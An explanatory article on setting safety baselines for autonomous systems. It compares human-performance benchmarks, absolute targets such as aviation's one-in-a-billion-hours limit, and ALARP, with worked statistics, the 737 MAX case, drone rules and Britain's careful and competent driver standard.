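# Choosing Safety Baselines for Autonomous Systems: Current Human Performance or an Absolute Target

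## Three ways to set a safety baseline

A safety baseline is the level of safety against which someone judges a technical system, before or during its operation. Railways, airliners and chemical plants have long had such baselines. Autonomous systems, which work without a human operator, reopen the question of how to set one because many take over jobs in which people already cause accidents at a known rate. A regulator can hold the machine to that human rate, set a limit that doesn't depend on human performance, or ask whether the makers have reduced the risk as far as they reasonably could. The same machine may pass under one approach and fail under another.

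Suppose a company asks a transport authority for permission to run driverless taxis in a city. Its cars use an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions, without human supervision. In tests, the cars have covered ten million miles without a death. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes the European procedure, in which the manufacturer submits a safety case, an argument backed by evidence, and the authority decides whether the cars may go on the road. To judge whether ten million miles without a death is good enough, the authority must first decide what to compare the fleet with, how to measure exposure (the miles, hours or trips over which harm adds up) and which kind of harm to count.

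The unit of exposure greatly affects how much road death rates vary across the United States. According to figures compiled in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* (Koopman, 2023), Wyoming had 25.4 road deaths per 100,000 people in 2019 and the District of Columbia had 3.3, a gap of nearly eight to one. Per mile driven, the widest gap was 3.4 to one, between South Carolina and Massachusetts.

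A safety baseline can count different kinds of harm. American roads in 2019 saw about 36,000 deaths, 2.7 million injuries and 6.8 million police-reported crashes. A fleet with no deaths may still have a bad injury record. A regulator who wants to combine these harms into one total needs to weight them, and there is no standard set of weights. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) simply assumes that a fatal accident is ten times as bad as one with severe injuries.

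### Comparative baselines

A comparative baseline is based on the safety of the system that the new one replaces. French railway engineers call this principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). It requires the new system to carry no more risk overall than an equivalent system already in service. The European railway safety standard EN 50126 includes this principle.

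The rule is easy to apply when a good reference system exists. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) gives the example of station platforms. Builders have made them in much the same way for more than 170 years and people widely accept them as safe enough, so by this rule the risk of another one is acceptable too. But long acceptance isn't evidence that a safer platform couldn't have been built. For driverless cars, the choice of reference system is also open to dispute. Simon Burton, an automotive safety engineer, points out in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020) that one could treat an ADS as a fundamentally new technology, with no previous system to match.

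Positive risk balance applies the same idea to road traffic. It requires an automated system to cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. The phrase goes back to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the German transport minister appointed. Under its rule 2, licensing automated systems is unjustifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". A system only as safe as human drivers would satisfy GAMAB as EN 50126 defines it, but not rule 2. But usage varies. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe GAMAB itself as requiring a new system to be safer than the old one. For positive risk balance, they compare the automated system with a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle, which is harder to beat than the average car on the road.

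The Commission requires more than a positive balance compared with human drivers. Rule 2 also sets the aim of reducing harm to zero, and rule 5 requires the technology to prevent accidents wherever practically possible. Rule 3 accepts the risks that no available technology can remove, provided that the balance is positive. International rules have also adopted the comparison with human drivers. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), both the UN regulation on automated lane keeping and the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving start from human performance, as does the legal standard of a careful and competent driver.

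### Absolute targets

An absolute target is a limit on harm or failure that does not change with human performance. One example is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Another is minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) in EN 50126, which derives its limit from the death rate of the healthiest age group.

Death rates are lowest at about age ten, and the standard requires that a new technical system not add significantly to that minimum rate. Since people live with the risks of several technical systems at once, the standard allows each system to add at most a twentieth of the minimum. Using recent German mortality data, Junietz and colleagues put this limit at about 2.5 deaths per million people per year, which implies a minimum death rate of about 50 per million.

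This limit is severe compared with the death rate from road traffic, which was 110 per million people in the United States in 2019. If a driverless fleet took over all driving in the country and had the same death rate per mile as human drivers, it would satisfy GAMAB but cause more than 40 times as many deaths as the MEM limit allows.

A limit on a person's yearly risk allows a small fleet more deaths per kilometre than a large one, because people encounter the small fleet less often. Junietz and colleagues calculate this limit for other road users on German motorways. These people gain little from the automated cars, so the researchers allow only 0.25 deaths per million of them per year from new kinds of accident. They assume each person travels 4,000 kilometres a year on motorways. When automated cars make up 1% of traffic, the limit is about 6 deaths per billion kilometres, several times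 the present rate on those roads. At 10% of traffic, it is about 0.6, less than half the present rate. A fleet could therefore meet the target in its first year and exceed it later as its share of traffic grows, even if the cars don't change.

For users of the automated cars, who choose them and benefit from them, the same researchers add the two kinds of baseline, the present motorway rate and the MEM allowance, to get a limit of 2.15 deaths per billion kilometres. That is about 40% above the present rate for human drivers on motorways, so a regulator who applied positive risk balance would reject it.

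Absolute targets are derived from risks that people already accept or face. Researchers who studied tolerated risk, mostly during the nuclear power debates of the 1970s and 1980s, found that workers accepted a risk of death from their jobs of roughly 1 in 100,000 a year. The tolerable level was about ten times lower for risks people do not choose, such as a train crash, and lower still for risks from major technology. EN 50126 based its minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) limit on death rates from the 1980s, and Junietz and colleagues indicate that the limit has since fallen to about a quarter of its earlier value. It fell because the death rate of children declined, independently of any change in how safely people drive.

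### Effort-based rules

Other rules depend on how much further the makers could reduce the risk. The best known requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Above an upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefit, and below a lower limit, no further reduction is required. In between, the makers must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next reduction would be out of proportion to its benefit. EN 50126 names the principle but gives no values for the two limits. One engineering textbook that Junietz and colleagues cite sets the upper limit at the yearly risk of dying on the road, about 1 in 10,000, and the lower limit at the chance of a lightning strike, about 1 in 10 million. The upper limit in this version of ALARP is therefore also based on human driving.

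Two fleets with the same crash rate can get different results under ALARP. If one maker left out a cheap sensor that would have prevented some of the crashes, its fleet fails, while the other may pass. The University of York article gives the example of an ADS that is more likely than a human to misclassify highway workers and drive into them. Nearly all of the road network has no such workers, so the collisions would be rare and the fleet's average could still look excellent. Burton doubts that a court or the public would tolerate these collisions, and argues that engineers have a duty to remove risks that a more rigorous development process would have avoided, however rare the event.

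ALARP is vague, so somebody has to judge which costs are disproportionate, and the maker usually knows the costs better than the regulator does. Meeting the standard also doesn't guarantee an improvement on human drivers. An immature technology may be as safe as anyone can reasonably make it and still be worse than the average motorist.

### Turning human performance into a number

Comparative baselines sound less exact than absolute ones, but anyone who has counts of harm and exposure can write them as numbers. ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise in cars even when no part has failed, contains a worked case that Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out. It concerns automatic emergency braking, which may brake for no reason and cause a collision from behind. The standard's example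 requires such false braking to be no more likely than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If all vehicles together travel a distance M in a year and have A rear-end collisions, then the average distance between collisions is

B = M / A

and the system must go at least that far between false alarms. To be cautious, the engineers take a high estimate of M and a low one of A, and they may multiply the result by a safety factor.

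For deaths on American roads the count comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. At an average speed of 30 miles per hour this becomes

1.10 / 100,000,000 × 30 = 0.00000033 deaths per hour,

about 3.3 in ten million. The speed is an assumption, and at 60 miles per hour the same rate per mile would give twice as many deaths per hour.

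NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published in November 2026, gives a lower rate for the first half of that year: 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or 3.1 deaths in ten million hours. First-half rates tend to be lower than full-year rates. The 2025 rate was 1.05 after six months and 1.10 for the full year. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the same six months as NHTSA's 1.02, so a regulator who adopts "the human rate" has to resolve a difference of about 10% before evaluating any driverless cars.

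Once both kinds of baseline are expressed as numbers, the remaining difference is whether the number changes when people drive better or worse. The American rate was 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 2014, rose to 1.38 in 2021 during the pandemic and fell to 1.19 in 2024. Judged by that rate, a hypothetical fleet that caused 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles every year, with the same cars and software, would have failed in 2014, passed comfortably in 2021 and narrowly failed in 2024. Against an absolute target, its result would have been the same each time. A moving baseline has the advantage of tightening as human driving improves, but it also loosens when people speed and drive drunk more often, and it is hard to see why that should make a machine more acceptable.

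Once automated cars are common, nobody can observe how many accidents there would have been without them. Junietz and colleagues propose to extrapolate the earlier trend in human driving and compare the safety of all traffic with it. At first they would tolerate a result one standard deviation worse than the trend, which on German motorways means about 23 more fatal accidents a year. By the time every car is automated, they want the result to be three standard deviations better than the trend.

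### Which driver to beat

A national average combines kinds of travel with very different death rates. *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), by the American transport research group TRIP, puts the death rate for motorcyclists at 36 times the rate for people in cars.

| Group or place | Year | Deaths per 100 million miles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US traffic | 2025 | 1.10 | NHTSA |
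| Rhode Island | 2025 | 0.47 | NHTSA |
| New Mexico | 2025 | 1.59 | NHTSA |
| Urban roads | 2019 | 0.86 | Koopman |
| Rural roads | 2019 | 1.65 | Koopman |
| Car occupants | 2024 | 0.78 | TRIP |
| Motorcyclists | 2024 | 28 | TRIP |

A taxi fleet that stays on city streets should be compared with the urban figure. A fleet with a rate of 1.0 there would beat the national average but do worse than the drivers around it. Local baselines can change sharply from year to year when they are based on few deaths. Rhode Island's rate of 0.47 is based on an estimated 37 deaths. The year before, it had 52 deaths and a rate of 0.68. The figure for car occupants leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, who make up 21% of all road deaths, so it should not be used to judge the total harm a fleet does.

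The average also includes drivers who are breaking the law. In Koopman's figures, alcohol plays a part in 28% of fatal crashes, speeding in 26% and distraction in 9%, with some crashes in more than one group. Removing only the alcohol-related share would lower a rate of 1.10 to about 0.8. This estimate is rough because it still counts the drunk drivers' miles, but it shows how much the baseline can change depending on which drivers are included. Koopman asks for a comparison with an attentive, sober driver in a new car, since the average American car is more than ten years old and lacks recent safety equipment. In the discussion after the talk, he said driverless cars need a hundredfold improvement, with a factor of ten because their true performance is uncertain and another factor of ten because they may shift harm onto different people.

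The comparator can also be the best system that the makers could have built with the time and money they had. Suppose a fleet causes 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles, and a feasible design would have caused 0.4. Over ten billion miles, human drivers at the 2025 rate would cause 110 deaths, the fleet 100 and the better design 40. The fleet saves ten lives compared with the average driver but causes sixty more deaths than the better design. Those sixty deaths are its opportunity cost, the harm that a better available choice would have prevented. The drawback is that the better design was never built, so its death rate can only be estimated, and the company will usually dispute the estimate.

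### What a clean record can prove

Whichever baseline the authority picks, it still has to check whether the fleet meets it. Ten million miles without a death is only weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is just 0.11, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have no deaths about nine times out of ten.

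The rule of three puts a figure on what such a record can show. Assume that fatal crashes happen independently of one another and at a constant rate r per mile, which is the Poisson model that ISO 21448 also uses. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would still have had a 5% chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996 / n, or about 3 / n.

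For ten million miles, this gives an upper bound of 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. The taxi company can rule out only rates higher than that. To lower the bound to 1.10, it would need to drive about 270 million miles without a fatal crash. A single fatal crash would raise the bound to about 4.7 / n and the distance needed to about 430 million miles. Demonstrating Koopman's hundredfold improvement from deaths alone would take 27 billion miles.

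A thousand cars that average 30 miles per hour for ten hours a day would need two and a half years to cover 270 million miles. The assumption of a constant rate is unlikely to hold that long, because the company will keep changing the software, and the University of York article notes that each change would in principle require the testing to start again. Injuries and minor crashes are far more frequent, so a test can measure their rates sooner, but it would not establish the rate of rarer, more serious crashes.

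An authority that insisted on statistical proof before granting permission would never grant it, since only a fleet already on the road can collect the miles needed for that proof. Junietz and colleagues accept this and argue that aviation has worked under the same constraint for decades. In Airbus accident data, each new generation of airliner began with a higher rate of fatal accidents than the aircraft already in service, and became the safest after five to ten years. A strict GAMAB test in the first years of service would have grounded them all. For cars, they suggest that the authority cap the number of vehicles at first, monitor accidents and near misses as aviation does, and require updates when a fault is found. The cap keeps the risk to other road users low while the true accident rate is unknown, but it also slows the collection of the miles needed to measure that rate.

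## Airliners: fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The best-known absolute target comes from airliner certification. Under rule 25.1309 of both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a system failure that would destroy a large aeroplane must be so improbable that nobody expects it to happen in the whole life of the fleet. This means no more than about one such failure in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The limit applies to each kind of failure separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. It also excludes accidents unrelated to the aircraft's systems, such as a crew flying a sound aircraft into a mountain.

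### Severity classes and their limits

A manufacturer first lists what could go wrong with the aircraft's systems, such as a loss of all hydraulic pressure or a false airspeed reading. It then works out what each of these "failure conditions" would do to the aircraft and the people on board. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance on the rule, sorts these effects into five classes of severity, with lower permitted probabilities for more severe effects.

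| Class | Effect of the failure | Required probability | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin or much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to do its job, or a few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
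| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

A failure is classed as remote if it may happen several times in the life of a fleet but not to every aircraft, and as extremely improbable if it should never happen to any aircraft of that type. The numerical limits apply to the average probability per flight hour, which engineers calculate by dividing the chance of the failure on a typical flight by the flight's length in hours. Because component failure rates are uncertain, the FAA may accept results up to three times the two strictest limits.

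The rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophic failure of the aircraft. Engineers must assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft survives. A part that failed once in a trillion hours would still break the rule if the aircraft could not fly without it. The FAA makes narrow exceptions, for instance where the supposed failure is physically implausible.

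A catastrophe therefore normally takes at least two failures, and their probabilities multiply. The calculation has to allow for a backup that has failed without anyone noticing. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present for a thousandth of the time, and the remaining component fails once in a million hours:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour.

If the remaining component fails once in 100,000 hours, the hidden fault must be present for no more than one ten-thousandth of the time, so the aircraft or its mechanics must check for it more often. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If one fault can disable both the main system and its backup, which is called a common-cause failure, the true probability is far higher than the product.

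### Where the figure came from

British regulators worked out the figure in the 1960s and 1970s, starting with the certification of Concorde. They reasoned in three steps. Severe accidents were happening about once in a million flight hours. Roughly 10% of them were due to the aircraft's systems, which gave one in ten million hours. If an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, each could have a hundredth of that:

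10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The Concorde standard limited all catastrophic failures together to 10⁻⁷ and gave no figure for any one of them. Checking the total meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, which the British authority found impractical. In its later general requirements, it gave each failure condition an equal share of the total. The European version of the guidance, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, states that the number of conditions, one hundred, was assumed "arbitrarily". The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the values since.

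This absolute target therefore began as a comparative baseline. EASA explains the second step by saying that systems in new designs should not cause serious accidents more often than systems in existing aircraft did. French railway engineers call this principle GAMAB, but the aviation regulators made the comparison once and never repeated it. If serious accidents became ten times rarer and the other two steps stayed the same, the calculation would give 10⁻¹⁰. The FAA also relies on past performance when it defends the old values, arguing that aircraft certified with them have proved acceptably safe in service. Because the target is fixed, it gives manufacturers no reason to match the improvement in flight safety since Concorde.

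The FAA warns that its probability values are not accident-rate goals, and adding them up shows why. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, would fly roughly 100 million hours. One failure condition at the limit has about a 10% chance of occurring in that time. If all hundred conditions were at the limit, the fleet could expect ten catastrophes, even though each condition alone would count as something that should never happen. In practice, many conditions are well below the limit.

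The figure is also easy to misuse in comparisons with cars. The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to one failure condition among a hundred, and one catastrophe can kill everyone on board. It is therefore misleading to call it more than 300 times stricter than the road figure, which is about 3.3 deaths caused by American drivers in ten million vehicle hours. With all hundred conditions at the limit and 150 people on each aircraft, system failures alone could cause 150 deaths in ten million flight hours, about 45 times the road figure per vehicle hour. For a single passenger, the risk would be one in ten million per hour, about a third of the road figure. A driverless car company that promised "aviation-grade" safety would have to say whether it meant the limit for each failure condition, deaths per vehicle hour, or risk per passenger hour.

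### Why testing cannot show it

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without one. A single aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years. The fleet of 1,000 in the example above would need about 900 years, and its actual service life would be too short to provide much evidence. Even if the true failure rate were ten times the limit, the fleet would have a 37% chance of retiring without such a failure.

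For hardware, engineers avoid the problem by testing parts. Showing that a pump fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which a hundred pumps can complete in about four months. The engineers then multiply the failure rates of the pump and its backup, which works because the two pumps wear out independently.

Software doesn't wear out, but its faults are present from the first day, and it fails whenever it receives an input that triggers one. Running a second copy on another computer gives no protection against such a fault, because both copies will fail on the same input. Testers also can't easily generalise from the inputs they have tried. A bridge that carries ten tonnes will carry nine, but a program that handles 8 and 10 correctly may still fail at 9. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based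 Systems*, add that building the same functions in hardware would not help much, because the difficulty comes from the complexity of the design.

The same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to measure such low failure rates in software. Their example in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* was a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, a requirement ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A tester running one copy would wait on average more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

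Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts. One is to record how quickly a program improves as developers remove bugs, and extrapolate. They tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 after six bugs were removed. If the trend continued, reaching the required rate would mean removing 23 bugs. But each bug removed makes the next one harder to find, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the testing of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

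The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the computers vote, so that one version's mistake is outvoted by the other two. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

At one input a second, this comes to about one failure in 100 million hours, calculated without running a test that long. But the calculation assumes that programmers make mistakes independently, and different people often make mistakes on the same difficult part of a specification. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Without independence, the hourly chance of failure in the example could be as high as one in a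 hundred. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, even a 100-year test would probably reveal no shared failures, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

Butler and Finelli saw only two ways out, to relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach or to give up measuring whether the software meets it, and they found neither appealing. But relaxing the requirement is less of a concession where human performance is poor. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the present risk. If surgeons made a certain serious error in one operation in a thousand, about 3,000 robotic operations without that error could show that the robot did no worse. A comparative baseline may therefore protect patients better than a stricter absolute target, because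 somebody can check whether the machine meets it.

### What certification relies on instead

For a simple system, the FAA accepts exhaustive tests. A complex system has too many possible states to test, or even to list, so the FAA accepts what it calls development assurance. The developers write down everything the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the finished design meets them. They must also show that the design keeps faults from spreading. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the industry standard DO-178C requires tests to show that each condition in every decision in the program can change that decision's outcome by itself.

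None of this produces a failure rate. The standard offers no guidance on predicting one from development data because, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini note that people who quote the 10⁻⁹ requirement usually exclude software faults from it. They consider this unreasonable, arguing that if engineers treat every other risk on an aircraft numerically, they should have to demonstrate the reliability of its software numerically too. The FAA holds that the probability values are meant only for hazards engineers can control statistically, and that even a result of 10⁻⁹ is not sufficient when experience indicates that the failure can happen.

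Littlewood and Strigini make the stronger argument about what can be concluded from the one-in-a-billion figure. An airliner is certified partly on calculated failure rates and partly on a judgement that careful work has left no lethal fault in the software. The main evidence for that judgement is the service record of earlier aircraft. A new type's own record can eventually confirm that its systems together meet the older limit of 10⁻⁷ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Thirty million hours without such a failure would be enough, which a fleet of 1,000 would fly in about nine years.

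### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In response, MCAS, a program Boeing had added to improve the aircraft's handling, repeatedly pushed the nose down as if it were too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

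The requirement that no single failure be catastrophic did not rule this out, because Boeing had put the failure in a lower class. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The limit for that class is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a single failure may be the cause. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem, pull back on the control column, correct the aircraft's trim and, if necessary, switch off the motor that was moving the tail.

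Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator, but without simulating the sensor fault. Real crews faced a shaking control column and warnings of unreliable airspeed and altitude as the nose went down. A US House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session and described the result as catastrophic.

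The assumption that pilots would recover was plausible. On the day before the first crash, another crew met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. But if MCAS misfired once in 100,000 hours, the limit for a major failure, pilots would have to recover in all but one case in 10,000 to keep the resulting crashes to one in a billion hours. If they failed in one case in 100, crashes would be a hundred times more frequent than the limit for catastrophic failures. No one had measured which of these failure rates was closer to the truth.

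After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet would have about fifteen fatal accidents over its lifetime. It issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, and allowed it back into service in November 2020 with a version of MCAS that compares both sensors and activates only once each time the nose rises too far.

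Congress responded with a law in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 guidance implements part of it by calling for clear documentation of failure modes and of the time pilots need to respond. Manufacturers must now verify that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. But the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. If the warning is recognisable and the workload bearable, the analysis may treat the pilots' response as successful, so the calculated 10⁻⁹ can still assume zero chance of error in that response.

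### Drones and "equivalent level of safety"

Small drones carry nobody, so the rules for airliners fit them badly. Regulators first turned to "equivalent level of safety", a term from ordinary certification, where a manufacturer that can't meet a particular requirement may show that other features of the design make up for it. For drones, the term became a general baseline for comparison. EASA's 2009 policy on unmanned aircraft, for example, required that they pose no more risk to people or property on the ground than crewed aircraft of an equivalent category.

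The phrase doesn't specify which crewed aircraft to compare a drone with. A ten-kilogram drone has no crewed equivalent, and it would do far less damage in a crash than even the smallest aeroplane. Its equipment could fail much more often than an aeroplane's and people on the ground would still be as safe.

A method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment) turns this idea into numbers. Its authors are the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of experts from national aviation authorities, and EASA uses it for drone flights of medium risk. The target for people on the ground is no more than one death in a million flight hours, a level that JARUS chose to match crewed aviation. In simplified form,

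deaths per hour = losses of control per hour × deaths per loss of control.

An operator first works out the ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the population density below, and can lower it with measures such as a parachute. The operator separately assesses the chance of meeting crewed aircraft. Together, the two results place the flight on a scale from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the operator must supply about the drone, its crew and its procedures. Each step up the scale cuts the permitted rate of losing control tenfold, from once in ten hours at level I to once in a million hours at level VI.

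Suppose a drone crosses a town where one crash in a hundred would kill somebody. To meet the target, it must lose control at most once in 10,000 hours. A hundred drones each flying 300 hours without losing control would be enough to show this. Operators can therefore test the target over most of the scale, because SORA allows more frequent failures where they would harm few people. But the target limits deaths per flight hour, so total deaths can grow with traffic. It allows one death a year at a million flight hours a year, and a hundred deaths a year at a hundred million.

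The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

In the United States, regular drone flights beyond the operator's sight still depend on waivers that the FAA grants to individual operators. In August 2025 the agency proposed a general rule, Part 108, that would let manufacturers declare that their drones meet accepted industry standards instead of going through the full certification required for an airliner. According to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the final text has been under White House review since 10 July 2026, and the FAA missed Congress's 7 December deadline.

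The main dispute is over right of way. Under the proposal, a drone would in some circumstances have priority over a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whatever equipment it carries. The proposal might well keep the average collision rate low, since a drone can easily avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. The remaining risk would fall mostly on pilots whose aircraft do not, who would have to spot and avoid a small drone by eye.

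### Systems that learn

Machine learning undermines both supports that certification uses in place of a measured failure rate. Development assurance starts from written requirements, but developers often choose machine learning because they can't write down the desired behaviour, such as how to recognise a runway in every kind of light. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, list this among the obstacles to verifying such systems. They also point out that current safety arguments rely on handing control back to a human when automation reaches its limits. A more autonomous aircraft would have to deal with the problem itself.

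EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist a human or work together with one, and leaves the harder case of more autonomous systems for later. It proposes replacing part of the usual development assurance with "learning assurance", in which developers must show that the training data represent the conditions the system will meet and that the trained model performs well on data it has not seen. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. The statistical limits on software testing apply here too. If a model makes no mistakes on three million independent test images, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a million images. At ten images a second, an aircraft would process a million images in about 28 hours.

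## British and UN rules: as safe as a careful and competent driver

Aviation regulators fixed a number and then had to ask whether anyone could show that an aircraft met it. For cars, Britain and the United Nations chose a human standard and left out the number. Under both sets of rules, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver, meaning a skilled, attentive and unimpaired person. (The UN rules say "competent and careful".)

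The phrase comes from British criminal law. A motorist drives carelessly if the driving falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver, and dangerously if it falls far below. The court looks at what one person did on one occasion, so it doesn't need to know how often careful and competent drivers crash. No official statistics count their crashes separately. Someone who wants to use the phrase as a safety baseline for a fleet of automated vehicles needs either that crash rate or a way to set the baseline without it.

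### How Britain chose its baseline

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists the three safety standards the commissions consulted on: a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver.

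The same fleet can pass one of these standards and fail another. Suppose average drivers have ten injury crashes over some distance and are to blame for six, while a fleet has five over the same distance and is to blame for one. The fleet is safer than the average driver but fails the no-fault standard. Whether it matches a competent and careful driver depends on how many crashes such a driver would have had, and that figure is missing.

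All respondents agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed beyond that. In their January 2022 report, the Commissions therefore left the choice to politicians and recommended a law requiring the transport secretary to publish a standard. The government of the day proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. Some wanted a more ambitious standard, others doubted that the cars could reach this one or that it would reduce collisions, and many asked what it meant.

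The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 wrote the phrase into law and added a second aim. It requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than they would be without them.

A fleet can match careful drivers and still make the roads more dangerous. Suppose careful drivers cause 60 injuries over a distance in which average drivers cause 100. A fleet that matches the careful drivers prevents 40 injuries if all its passengers would otherwise have travelled in ordinary cars. But cheap robotaxis also attract people who would have taken the train or stayed at home. If these trips make up 40% of the fleet's miles, the fleet causes 60 injuries and replaces driving that would have caused 60, so it prevents none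 overall. Above that share, it adds injuries even though every car meets the standard. Conversely, a fleet that caused 80 injuries and replaced only average drivers would make the roads safer while falling short of the standard.

The Department for Transport published its draft of the statement, which contains ten principles, on 17 June 2026. Self-driving vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, behave predictably, and deal safely with emergency services and other road users, especially vulnerable ones. They should drive themselves only within their design limits, and should improve road safety for everyone without disproportionately increasing risk for any group. The department left cyber resilience to other rules.

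The tenth principle, on designing for local conditions, comes closest to defining the comparison. If a company compares its cars with human drivers, its data should come from similar places and circumstances, and should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This rules out a national average that includes drunk drivers, but the principle provides no method for calculating a crash rate for the drivers who qualify. That calculation requires both their number of crashes and the miles they drove. Police reports may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

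The Act would allow a standard higher than the careful and competent driver, but the draft principles set the minimum at "equivalent". The transport secretary must have particular regard to the principles when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, and must report every year on how well authorised vehicles perform.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have responded by early December. Parliament must approve the final statement. The department expects the whole framework to be in place in the second half of 2027, according to its summary of an earlier call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026).

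### Is the bar too low for a machine?

The call for evidence ran from June to September 2025 and drew 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Several respondents thought the careful and competent driver too low a standard. According to the Department for Transport, they argued that it implied accepting the current number of deaths and serious injuries, that it was unambitious for machines that can detect more than people and never get distracted, and that the public would expect a far greater improvement. One suggested alternative was to make the cars ten times safer than human drivers.

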